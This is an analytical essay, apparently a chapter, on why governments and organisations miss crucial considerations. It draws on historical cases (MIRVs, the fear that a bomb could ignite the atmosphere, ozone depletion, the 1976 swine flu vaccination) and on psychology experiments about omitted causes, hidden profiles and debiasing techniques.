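He gave a fuller explanation in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in *Time* in March 1983. President Johnson had started the programme, and it was the only new offensive weapons programme with funding at a time when the Soviet missile force was growing quickly. The administration doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. He wrote that it had also hinted at a ban, but the Soviets had ignored the hints.

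Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst and co-founder of the Stimson Center, did not believe Kissinger's regret over MIRVs. In Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), he cites a memo of 13 July 1970 in which Kissinger told Nixon that American land-based missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviets had MIRVs too. He also asks why anyone would only hint at something so important. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, remembered Kissinger joking that the Soviets were clever to propose banning a weapon that only the Americans had. The United States offered a ban, but on conditions that Moscow was bound to refuse, including inspections of its anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the offer would give the administration a good public posture.

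In *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), Krepon goes further and says that every key participant "knew full well" what would follow from deploying MIRVs. An official advisory committee under John McCloy had told the Nixon administration that it could monitor a ban on flight tests without inspectors on Soviet soil. Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs anyway, because the Soviets were deploying 200 to 300 new missiles a year and Congress was reluctant to pay for more American ones. On this reading, the participants considered the danger and accepted it, so this was not a case of neglect.

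A third account, Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, describes a gamble in which Nixon and Kissinger hoped that MIRVs would restore American superiority but misjudged how fast the Soviets would build their own. This was a wrong estimate, like misjudging the cost of concrete for a dam, though correcting an error this large could have reversed the decision.

The memo of July 1970 is the best evidence, because Kissinger wrote it before the outcome was known. It rules out a failure of discovery, and because it was addressed to the president, it almost rules out a failure of transmission. It fits both Krepon's account and Kieninger's, since a person can foresee a danger and still expect it to arrive much later than it does. It does not show what Kissinger understood in 1969, or what the other participants knew. The memoirs that Krepon quotes appeared years afterwards,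 so his claim about every participant goes beyond his evidence. Kissinger's regret is even weaker evidence, because a statesman whose policy has gone wrong may find it easier to admit that he thought too little than that he foresaw the harm and accepted it.

William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger's, called the refusal to ban MIRVs a "truly fateful decision" that damaged American security. He also doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced the Pentagon to accept a MIRV ban and tight limits on missile defence, and then persuaded the Soviets to agree. If he was right, the case belongs at least partly under action, because fuller reflection in 1969 might have changed Kissinger's mind without changing the outcome.

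### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more reactions, the reaction might spread around the world.

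Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how he travelled by train from Berkeley and Compton drove him to a holiday house on a lake in Michigan. They decided they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, another of the Berkeley physicists, had meanwhile calculated whether the reaction could happen. In an interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that he found it "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer were quickly convinced. Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski check the problem in detail at Los Alamos.

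The fire can spread only if the hot air gains energy faster than it loses it. The reactions add energy, while the electrons in the air give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in a secret report in 1946. They defined a safety factor as the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain, and found that it stayed above one at every temperature they considered, though it shrank as the air got hotter.

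Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that every collision of two nuclei produced a reaction, however slowly the nuclei were moving. If that rate was wrong, the air could only be safer than they calculated. This is a good answer to the problem Ord and colleagues raise about tiny risks, because the conclusion doesn't depend on getting the uncertain number right. But the calculation didn't cover everything, and the report ends with a mention of the distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and a call for further work.

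Jason Matheny, a former director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says instead that physicists did the calculations only after the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. The surviving report dates from 1946, but Bethe remembered settling the question before the test, and Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943. Teller also wrote to a colleague in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations. This implies that they had reached conclusions before the test.

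Matheny's complaint is stronger if it is about experiments. Oppenheimer and Compton wanted experiments in 1942, but the measurements were not made until the early 1950s, with an accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The results confirmed that nitrogen nuclei react less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. Because of secrecy, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government was interested.

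Compton, who had worried most, also never saw the reassuring calculations, according to Bethe. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview in which Compton said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race, and that he had approved the test after working out the odds. Horgan gives these as slightly less than one in three million, and other accounts as slightly less than three in a million. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood and that there was no chance at all. In 1975 the physicist H. C. Dudley used the interview to raise the alarm again.

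### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe to handle but also lets them survive for 50 to 100 years. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light.

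The warning about CFCs quickly reached people who could judge it. In *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, Rowland (1995) recalls sending an early copy of the paper to Paul Crutzen, a leading ozone expert in Stockholm, who invited him to lecture there. Crutzen had shown in 1970 that nitrogen oxides also destroy ozone. In the interview *Paul J. Crutzen* (Gräslund, 2000), he explains that aircraft makers were then planning hundreds of supersonic airliners that would release these gases in the stratosphere. Before that, perhaps a handful of scientists studied the ozone layer. Very few of the airliners ever flew, but concern about them brought in large sums for research, so the experts and the money were already there when the CFC warning came.

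Several countries restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, but according to the press release for the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, international negotiations gained real urgency only in 1985. That year, Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing, far more than earlier calculations had implied. Crutzen says no model had predicted the loss. Scientists had thought the Antarctic stratosphere was one of the safest places for ozone, but ice particles form there below about −80°C, and reactions on their surface turn fairly stable chlorine compounds into reactive ones. The rate of ozone destruction is proportional to the square of the amount of chlorine. Human emissions had multiplied the chlorine by about six, so ozone was disappearing about 36 times as fast as it would naturally.

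Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, thirteen years after the warning. Crutzen thinks politicians do nothing while scientists say "maybe so but maybe not". He thinks this stage was short because researchers established the cause of the hole in three or four years. The dates only partly fit his explanation, since governments signed two years after Farman's paper, before researchers had established the cause. But the original treaty only required industrial countries to halve their production of CFCs. These countries agreed to end production later, when the evidence was much stronger, and stopped in 1996. Crutzen expected the hole to take another 30 to 100 years to disappear.

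Molina and Rowland were right about the danger, but an event they had not predicted finally moved governments to act. Luck also played a part in the choice of chemicals. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) considered what would have happened if industry had developed similar compounds with bromine instead of chlorine. Atom for atom, bromine destroys far more ozone. He thought there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Nobody had thought about the effect of releasing either element before 1974, so if industry had used bromine, the same warning that year could have come too late, even with the same scientists ready to receive it.

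### What differed between the cases

| Case | Who checked | Time available | What they could measure | What acting on the warning required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire damage | Critics outside the planning staff, then Brode | Decades | Burned cities, but no method for predicting fires before the 1980s | Asking for fewer warheads |
| MIRVs | A committee that advised on monitoring a ban | About three years | Flight tests | Giving up the only new offensive weapon with funding |
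| Ignition of the air | Bethe, then Konopinski | Three years | Very little before Trinity | Nothing, because the answer was reassuring |
| Ozone | Scientists who already had research money | Thirteen years before the treaty | Ozone over Antarctica | Switching to other propellants and coolants |

Time alone cannot explain the difference, because the planners who ignored fire had far more time than anyone else. Measurable signs cannot explain it either, because the Los Alamos physicists had almost no data on the reaction that worried them. Measurements mattered most for ozone, where the treaty depended on persuading governments and manufacturers who could not follow the chemistry.

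Giving someone the job of checking probably helps, but only if the people in charge want the answer. Kistiakowsky went to the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, found the flaw and told the president, but the planning staff carried on. Teller and Oppenheimer listened to Bethe, and they had a strong reason to, since they would have died with everyone else if he had been wrong, whereas a planner who ordered too many warheads suffered no consequences.

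Substitutes made it easier to act on the ozone warning. A manufacturer can put a different gas in a spray can and the customer hardly notices, whereas Nixon's advisers believed they had no affordable substitute for MIRVs. The ignition check is a weaker example of people acting on a warning than it first appears, because the physicists never had to give anything up. Compton's statement that he would have stopped the project is a recollection from fourteen years after the war, and nobody can know whether he would have.

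The four cases differ in at least five ways, so they cannot establish which difference mattered most. Anyone who picks such cases also knows how they ended and could probably find others that suggest a different lesson.

### Hindsight and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) is the best-known collection of such cases. It covers hazards such as asbestos, overfishing and lead in petrol. In most of the cases, somebody gave an early warning and the authorities did nothing. To guard against hindsight, the editors asked contributors to the first volume to judge officials by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

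Judging each case fairly does not correct for how the editors chose the cases. Suppose officials ignore 350 warnings, and 50 turn out to be true. A historian who studies the 50 disasters will find an ignored warning before each one, and may conclude that officials should always listen. But only one warning in seven was true. Heeding them all could still be right if a disaster costs more than seven times as much as a precaution. The historian cannot tell from the disasters alone, because that requires knowing how many warnings were false and what it would have cost to act on them.

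The choice of cases also affects what we can learn from them about the four points of failure. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats, in a footnote, the first volume's conclusion that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. That may be true in general, but the agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that the editors' first question to contributors was when the first credible scientific warning appeared. A hazard that nobody noticed in time would have no such warning and would make a poor chapter, so a collection put together this way will contain few failures of discovery, however common they are.

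For the first volume, the editors also looked for cases in which governments had acted on a warning that proved false. They invited industry to suggest some but found none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collects 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and checks each against the scientific literature. It counts a case as a false alarm only if the authorities had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave high confidence, at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist.

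Only four of the 88 cases passed. In those four, the United States planted extra maize in 1971 for fear of a blight that did not return, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976, and was slow to allow the irradiation of food. About a third of the other cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain. The rest included alarms that no government had acted on, such as the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, and cases in which removing one risk would have created another.

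This result is striking because critics of regulation compiled the list, so it ought to contain more false alarms than a random sample of warnings. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected warnings, but their method cannot support that comparison because it leaves out every false warning that governments ignored. A minister who has just received a warning needs to know how common those are.

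Counting a case as a false alarm also requires strong evidence of no harm, while counting it as a real risk requires only evidence of some harm. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged certain sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir. The critics had argued that acid rain posed little or no threat, and some of them could accept that finding and still think the controls too expensive. Four in 88 is therefore a sound count of warnings that proved almost entirely baseless after governments had acted on them, but it does not show how often governments overreacted to a small risk.

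Responding to a false alarm is not always a mistake. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. As far as anyone knew, a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford committed 135 million dollars to vaccinate all 200 million Americans. About 40 million had the injection, the epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme led to some deaths.

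The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 4 percent, using the 1957 figure, or 7 percent, using the 1968 figure. Given what experts believed in March 1976, it was reasonable to put the chance higher than that.

The officials' mistake was not properly considering a suggestion from one member of the government's vaccine committee to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few members reportedly dismissed it during a break because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. Their concern was serious, since in 1957 the flu had arrived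 early, when only about a quarter of the doses had been used. But storing the vaccine would have kept the choice open, and as things turned out, waiting would have caused no deaths.

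## Experiments on what people leave out of their decisions

The swine flu committee never properly discussed storing the vaccine, and nobody can rerun the meeting to find out whether a discussion would have changed its advice. Psychologists can run a similar test by giving two groups the same problem, withholding some of the facts from one group, and comparing the answers. We then know exactly what that group was missing, which we rarely do in the historical cases. But the problems are usually small, and the participants are often students.

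### Causes that drop off the list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published in 1978, in which college students looked at a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged on each branch. Some students saw a tree with three of the named branches removed, so they should have counted the failures from those branches under "all other problems".

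They moved only a small part of them. The third column shows what "all other problems" should have received, judging by the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Share "other" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
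| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. They did better than Slovic and colleagues suggest in calling them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. The mechanics should have added 38 percentage points to "other" and added 15.5, or about 40 percent of the needed correction. Students with the same branches missing made only 16 percent of the needed correction. A sample of sixteen mechanics is too small to be conclusive, but a later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't correct fully.

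Nobody in the experiment checked how often cars actually fail for each reason, so we know only that the two sets of answers can't both be right. Students who saw the full tree may have attributed too many failures to the extra branches because those branches were on the page.

Another possible explanation is that people reasonably trusted whoever drew the tree to have listed the main problems. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this by varying how believable the cover story was. They also tested whether people fail to think of the missing causes and whether they are unsure which branch a cause belongs on. They concluded that failing to think of the causes is a widespread threat to estimates of this kind, and that unclear branches add to it.

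In a second study, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail overall. A short list of dangers can therefore make a project look safer.

An error of this size could stop a planner from searching for missing considerations. Suppose a planner who saw a thorough diagram would put the chance of an unlisted reversing factor at 0.2. If a shorter diagram lowers that estimate by the same proportion as it did for the first group of students, the planner will put the chance at 0.06. In the earlier search example, searching was worthwhile only if the chance was above one in fifteen (about 0.067), so the planner would skip a search that would have doubled the plan's value.

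Slovic and colleagues also describe a test of seven internationally known engineers who specialised in soil and foundations. Each predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay under it gave way, and gave a range with a 50 percent chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and made independent errors, this would happen one time in 128. But engineers with similar training probably make similar errors, which makes the result weaker evidence of overconfidence.

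### Objectives people forget they have

People also forget things they want. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing an MBA course. The students then read a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the ones that applied to them, and marked which of those they had already written down. The 62 students who correctly completed the task ticked an average of 13.6 objectives but had thought of only 6.0 without help. Seventy-one percent had missed at least one of the five they then ranked highest, and 10 percent had missed the most important one.

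These students ranked the objectives just after seeing which ones they had missed, so they may have favoured their own ideas. In a second study, 70 executive MBA students completed the first part, and most ranked their objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which were their own. This time 35 percent had missed the objective they ranked most important.

For the third study, Bond and colleagues recruited students who were choosing a summer internship. The students had a week to think about their objectives and got an email reminder. The 28 who finished still missed, on average, 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had thought of.

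People may tick sensible-sounding things just because they see them on a list. Bond and colleagues added an objective that no student had mentioned to the ratings, and it scored only 2.9, so the students were not simply rating everything highly. But this objective had never been on the master list, so the check doesn't rule out careless ticking.

Keeney had found something similar in a real company. In 1995 he helped Seagate, a maker of disc drives, set objectives for a new software business built from firms it had bought. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, and sent each one a list to correct. Their combined list contained 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive had named 14. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list was what the company wanted. Unlike the students, they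 did not tick each item, so some may have accepted objectives they cared little about.

Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that the omissions made decisions worse. Suppose a student prefers one internship to another by 3 points on the objectives she listed. A forgotten objective that favours the other internship by 2 points would not change which one she should choose, but one that favours it by 5 points would, making it a crucial consideration. The studies measured how many objectives people missed and how much they cared about them, but not whether the options differed on those objectives.

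### Feeling that the information is complete

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested whether people with half the facts feel that something is missing, which might lead them to look for it. They recruited 1,261 Americans online to read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another, or stay where it was and hope for rain. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying and one neutral fact. Everyone else read the neutral fact and the three arguments for only one side.

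Of the people who read both sides, 55 percent recommended merging, compared with about 88 percent of those who read only the case for merging and about 23 percent of those who read only the case for staying. Yet all the groups rated their information as equally adequate, with a difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a margin of error of about 0.02. People with half the arguments were also slightly more confident in their recommendation, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65. The experiment repeated an earlier one by the same researchers, with similar results.

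The finding about adequacy is less surprising than it sounds because, as Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge, participants had no way of knowing that they had seen only half the information. The study's scale asked whether the information was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy as well as sufficient, so someone could give four good points a high score and still suspect that there were others. The difference in confidence is more informative, because three arguments on one side should not make anyone surer than six arguments on both, but it came from an exploratory analysis.

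Gehlbach and colleagues also predicted, wrongly, that people would stick to their first recommendation after reading the other half of the arguments. About a third of each group changed their minds, which brought the groups' results close to the 55 percent found among people who had seen everything from the start. Supplying the missing facts therefore worked, at least for an invented school about which nobody had prior opinions. It may work less well on people who are already committed to a project, such as an official who has spent ten years on a dam.

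An older experiment addressed the objection that participants could not have known what they were missing. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) had students at San Jose State University read about six legal cases and predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments, but were reminded for every case that the jurors had read both. The arguments contained no new facts, only fairly predictable points that a student could have worked out from each case's background summary.

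Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Those who read both predicted 11.3. Each student also gave a range they were 90 percent sure contained the true number. The ranges were 10.4 votes wide for students who read one side and 11.1 for those who read both, so students who knew less were again slightly more confident. Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments made larger errors than those who read both sides, but students who read only the defendant's did not.

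A gap of 2.8 votes in 20 is modest. It was larger in cases where both sides had strong arguments, which is also where a missing argument is most likely to reverse the verdict.

Many people in government and business have one side's evidence because their job is to argue for that side. Spamann (2024), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to represent one side in a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions leaned substantially towards their own side. The bias did not shrink when they were reminded that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy.

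A little knowledge can also make people too sure of themselves. In the experiments in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people tried to diagnose illnesses such as influenza and COVID-19 from ambiguous symptoms, some of them after a brief medical lesson. The lesson made them substantially overconfident, which affected how willing they were to look for more information. When participants had to go through all the evidence, those given the brief lesson were less accurate than those given no lesson or a long one. This difference disappeared when they could choose when to stop. The evidence for overconfidence therefore looks stronger than the evidence for reduced accuracy.

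### Facts that each member holds alone

Groups sometimes miss the right answer even when their members together have every fact they need. Psychologists study this with a hidden profile, a group task that members can solve only by sharing facts that each holds alone. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) used a hidden profile in which three people choose a manager from candidates A, B and C.

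| | Candidates A and C | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| What each person reads | 4 good points, 2 bad | 3 good points, 3 bad |
| What the three know together | 4 good points, 6 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |

All three people read the same four good points about A, but each reads a different pair of bad points. For B, mostly the good points differ. Each person therefore goes into the meeting preferring A or C, although together they have the evidence that B is better. As a check beforehand, eight board members read the complete profiles, and all eight chose B.

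The discussion doesn't have to be very thorough for B to come out ahead. Suppose the three people mention a fraction f of the facts that only one of them knows. Each person then hears 4f new good points about B and 4f new bad points about A. If we subtract bad points from good ones, B's score rises from 0 to 4f, while A's falls from 2 to 2 − 4f. B is ahead once

4f > 2 − 4f

which means once f is above one quarter.

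Coffeng and colleagues gave the task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in 47 groups of three. Only a fifth of the groups chose B. Groups tended to choose the candidate whom most members had favoured before the discussion, and they were satisfied with how they had made the decision. No one had tried the task on board members before, but experiments with students had produced similar results for decades. In the original experiment, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, 83 percent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, compared with 18 percent when the information was spread among the members.

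In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies of hidden profiles, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one member knew. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that brought out more of the unshared facts made better decisions.

Part of the reason is that a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. If three people each have an even chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three will come up seven times in eight, and a fact known to only one will come up half the time. Half is still well above the quarter that B needs, so either real groups mention far fewer private facts than this, or members hear them and keep to their first preference anyway. Coffeng and colleagues cite evidence that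 people are reluctant to give up an initial judgement when others contradict it. Some of the failure in hidden profiles lies in how members weigh information, although it is usually described as a failure to share it.

The task is harder than a real meeting in some ways. Nobody told the board members that their information sheets differed, and they had to hand the sheets back before the discussion. In a real meeting, a finance director knows that the lawyer has read different documents, and both can bring them along. In other ways the task is easier, because the instructor told the groups that one candidate was objectively the best, and nobody had a reason to withhold a fact.

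### Hurry and fast growth

People who are short of time look at less information. In experiments that Payne, Bettman and Johnson published in 1988, people chose between gambles on a computer that recorded which payoffs and probabilities they uncovered. Under time pressure, they worked faster and concentrated on the information that seemed most important. This was often sensible, since in the same researchers' simulations some simple shortcuts did better than a full calculation cut short by the time limit.

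The shortcut is safe if the person already knows which facts matter. Someone in a hurry would tend to skip a crucial consideration that looks like a minor technical point, such as what kind of rock lies under a dam.

Extra time doesn't necessarily help people think of what they have missed. The students in Bond and colleagues' first study finished in about 15 minutes and missed 56 percent of the objectives they later ticked. The internship students had a week and missed 53 percent. The comparison is rough because the two groups faced different decisions. Still, it fits the Cuban missile crisis, in which nobody used the extra days to look into the Luna launcher. Extra time seems to help mainly when somebody uses it to gather evidence or to prompt people with ideas that aren't their own.

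A planner can also misjudge how much time is left. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series of numbers that grew exponentially, by the same proportion at each step, and asked them to continue it by intuition. People greatly underestimated the growth, and it was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give an answer below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with it improved their answers.

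Suppose a problem doubles every month and becomes unmanageable after ten months, at about 1,000 times its original size. After five months it has grown only 32-fold, which is 3 percent of the way to the limit. An official who projects the growth so far in a straight line would expect to have more than twelve years left, when only five months remain. The official can therefore find, understand and accept a consideration but still plan to act on it years too late.

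In the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans underestimated how fast cases were growing, and that correcting the mistake increased their support for social distancing. The experiment measured support in a survey, where respondents gave up nothing by expressing it, and did not test whether a health ministry would close schools sooner. Unlike the participants, officials can also put the numbers into a spreadsheet, but this helps only if they have noticed that the growth is exponential.

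### Telling people that something is missing

The easiest remedy is to tell people that their list of objectives is incomplete. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked 295 MBA students for their objectives in choosing an internship. The students listed 6.4 objectives on average, and each then received one of six instructions.

| Instruction | Objectives added on average | Share who added any |
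|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning that people miss over half, then add any others | 2.77 | 88% |
| Same warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Same warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Same warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Same warning, with four categories to think about | 3.56 | 81% |

A plain request to check the list produced few additions, while the warning produced five times as many. Asking for a specific number produced even more, though students who were asked for nine fell well short. The students rated the new objectives almost as important as their original ones (7.23 versus 7.28 on a nine-point scale). However, the warning had told them that forgotten objectives are just as important as the ones people list, which may have influenced the ratings.

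In another study in the same paper, students who began with four sample objectives for choosing an MBA did not list reliably more objectives than students who began with a blank page, after Bond and colleagues adjusted for the samples. The students given samples also missed more of the objectives they later ticked (10.8 compared with 7.9). Three of the four samples concerned reputation or rankings, so they may have steered everyone towards the same part of the subject. A ministry that gives its reviewers a few typical risks to start with could narrow their thinking in the same way.

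All these results concern the number of ideas and how people rate them. Nobody checked whether the students with longer lists chose better internships.

Brenner and colleagues came closer to testing judgement. When people who had read one side of a legal case had to rate the strength of the other side, they neglected the missing arguments much less. Spamann's general reminder to be neutral did not help law students. This may be because the law students had a side to defend, but the objectives study suggests another reason. "Review your list" and "be neutral" are general instructions to do better, while rating the opponent's case and finding six more objectives are specific tasks.

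### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed badly, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the technique in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article. He cited a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington and wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it.

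Mitchell and colleagues asked people to explain events that had definitely happened or events that only might happen, then counted and classified the explanations. People who treated the event as certain gave more reasons, and more of their reasons were specific incidents. The experiment did not measure whether the reasons were correct. A longer list may well include more of the right reasons, but a team that lists 13 possible causes of failure instead of 10 may still miss the one that would make the plan fail.

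In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested a premortem on a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. This is an improvement only if they were too confident. If a premortem lowers confidence in good and bad plans alike, it will stop some of both. In the earlier search example, a one in four chance of a persuasive but mistaken objection was enough to cancel the benefit of searching. A proper test would be to give teams a mixture of sound and flawed plans and measure whether the premortem helps them distinguish between the two.

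Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, compared people's confidence with their accuracy, which makes it possible to distinguish justified doubt from mere pessimism. When people answered questions with two possible answers and listed reasons for and against each before saying how sure they were, their confidence matched their accuracy better. A second experiment suggested that the improvement came from writing down reasons against their own answer. But the questions had known answers, and people could list only the reasons that came to mind.

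### Appointing someone to disagree

A devil's advocate is a group member whose job is to argue against the option the others prefer. In the hidden-profile experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. The paper notes that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger, meaning the facts everyone shares point more firmly to the wrong answer.

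Coffeng and colleagues tried two other procedures on their board members. In 15 groups, each member had to speak for a different candidate. Another eight groups listed the pros and cons of all three. These groups felt more strongly that they had weighed the pros and cons properly, but they chose the best candidate no more often than the 24 groups without a procedure. In an earlier experiment, groups whose members were assigned candidates shared more information but again made no better decisions.

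The comparison was too small to rule out a useful effect. About a fifth of the 24 groups without a procedure succeeded, and a procedure would have had to raise that rate to about half in the other 23 for a standard statistical test to reliably detect the effect. Whether board members received a procedure also depended on which regional meeting they attended, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But Coffeng and colleagues also cite a 2015 review that found no robust effect on decision quality from devil's advocates, structured discussion or training in avoiding bias.

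Feeling more thorough could itself do harm. A board that has filled in a balance sheet may be less likely to commission the extra survey that would have shown it was wrong.

### From students to ministries

Some of these results have held up outside student samples. The mechanics and the board members made the same kinds of mistakes as students, though the mechanics' mistakes were smaller. The students choosing an internship had a real stake in the decision. Evidently, neither professional experience nor a personal stake removes the problem. However, no participant in these experiments had to decide whether to build a dam, and a few hours with a questionnaire are a poor substitute for a ten-year project.

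When a participant in an experiment overlooks an argument, nobody corrects the error, but in a government or company somebody else may catch it. A ministry can commission a geological survey, circulate a draft for comment and revise its decision a month later. Opposition parties and journalists look for what it has missed, and competitors may do the same to a company.

People in organisations also have reasons to withhold information that the experiments leave out. The board members gained nothing by hiding a fact about candidate B, and strangers in a group of three have no careers to protect. But a contractor may lose a dam contract by mentioning the rock, and a junior official may risk their career by telling a minister that a favourite project is a mistake. The experiments therefore do not necessarily exaggerate neglect.

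The biggest gap in this evidence is how often the problem occurs in real meetings. In a hidden-profile experiment, the researchers arrange for the shared facts to favour the wrong option in every meeting. In real meetings, the facts that everyone knows may usually favour the right one. Suppose they favour the wrong option in one meeting out of ten, and groups still choose correctly in a fifth of those meetings, as the Dutch boards did. Eight percent of all meetings would then go wrong for this reason, compared with 80 percent in the experiment. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and a better one would have to come from organisations' records.

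## Records of real organisations, including AI developers and governments

Minutes, transcripts, emails and dated forecasts can help show whether these mistakes are common outside the laboratory. People produced these records before they knew the outcome, so hindsight cannot have influenced them, although the writers may have had later readers in mind and organisations choose what to release. The records are better evidence about transmission and weighing than about discovery, because a consideration that nobody thought of will not appear in them.

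### Decisions with only one option

The management researcher Paul Nutt spent two decades studying how senior managers in the United States and Canada make decisions. *Surprising but true* (1999) covers 356 decisions, such as a bank dropping its Saturday service and a health department disposing of contaminated cattle. Nutt interviewed the person responsible for each decision and other key participants about how it was made, so his evidence lacks the main advantage of a written record. But he followed each decision for two years to see how it turned out.

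Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation was still using it at the end of that time. About 62 percent were in sustained use by this measure, but only 50 percent were in full use, which matches his headline finding that half of all decisions fail. The two measures are not entirely consistent, since among 21 decisions in which managers combined ideas from several other organisations, he reports more in full use (78 percent) than in sustained use (71 percent). In *Why Decisions Fail*, he adds that the true failure rate may be higher, because people tend to cover up failures that escape public attention.

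None of this measures neglect. Nutt's test would have counted UNICEF's wells in Bangladesh as a clear success, because families kept drinking from them for decades, and a dam that a ministry cancelled because a geologist found soluble rock as a failure.

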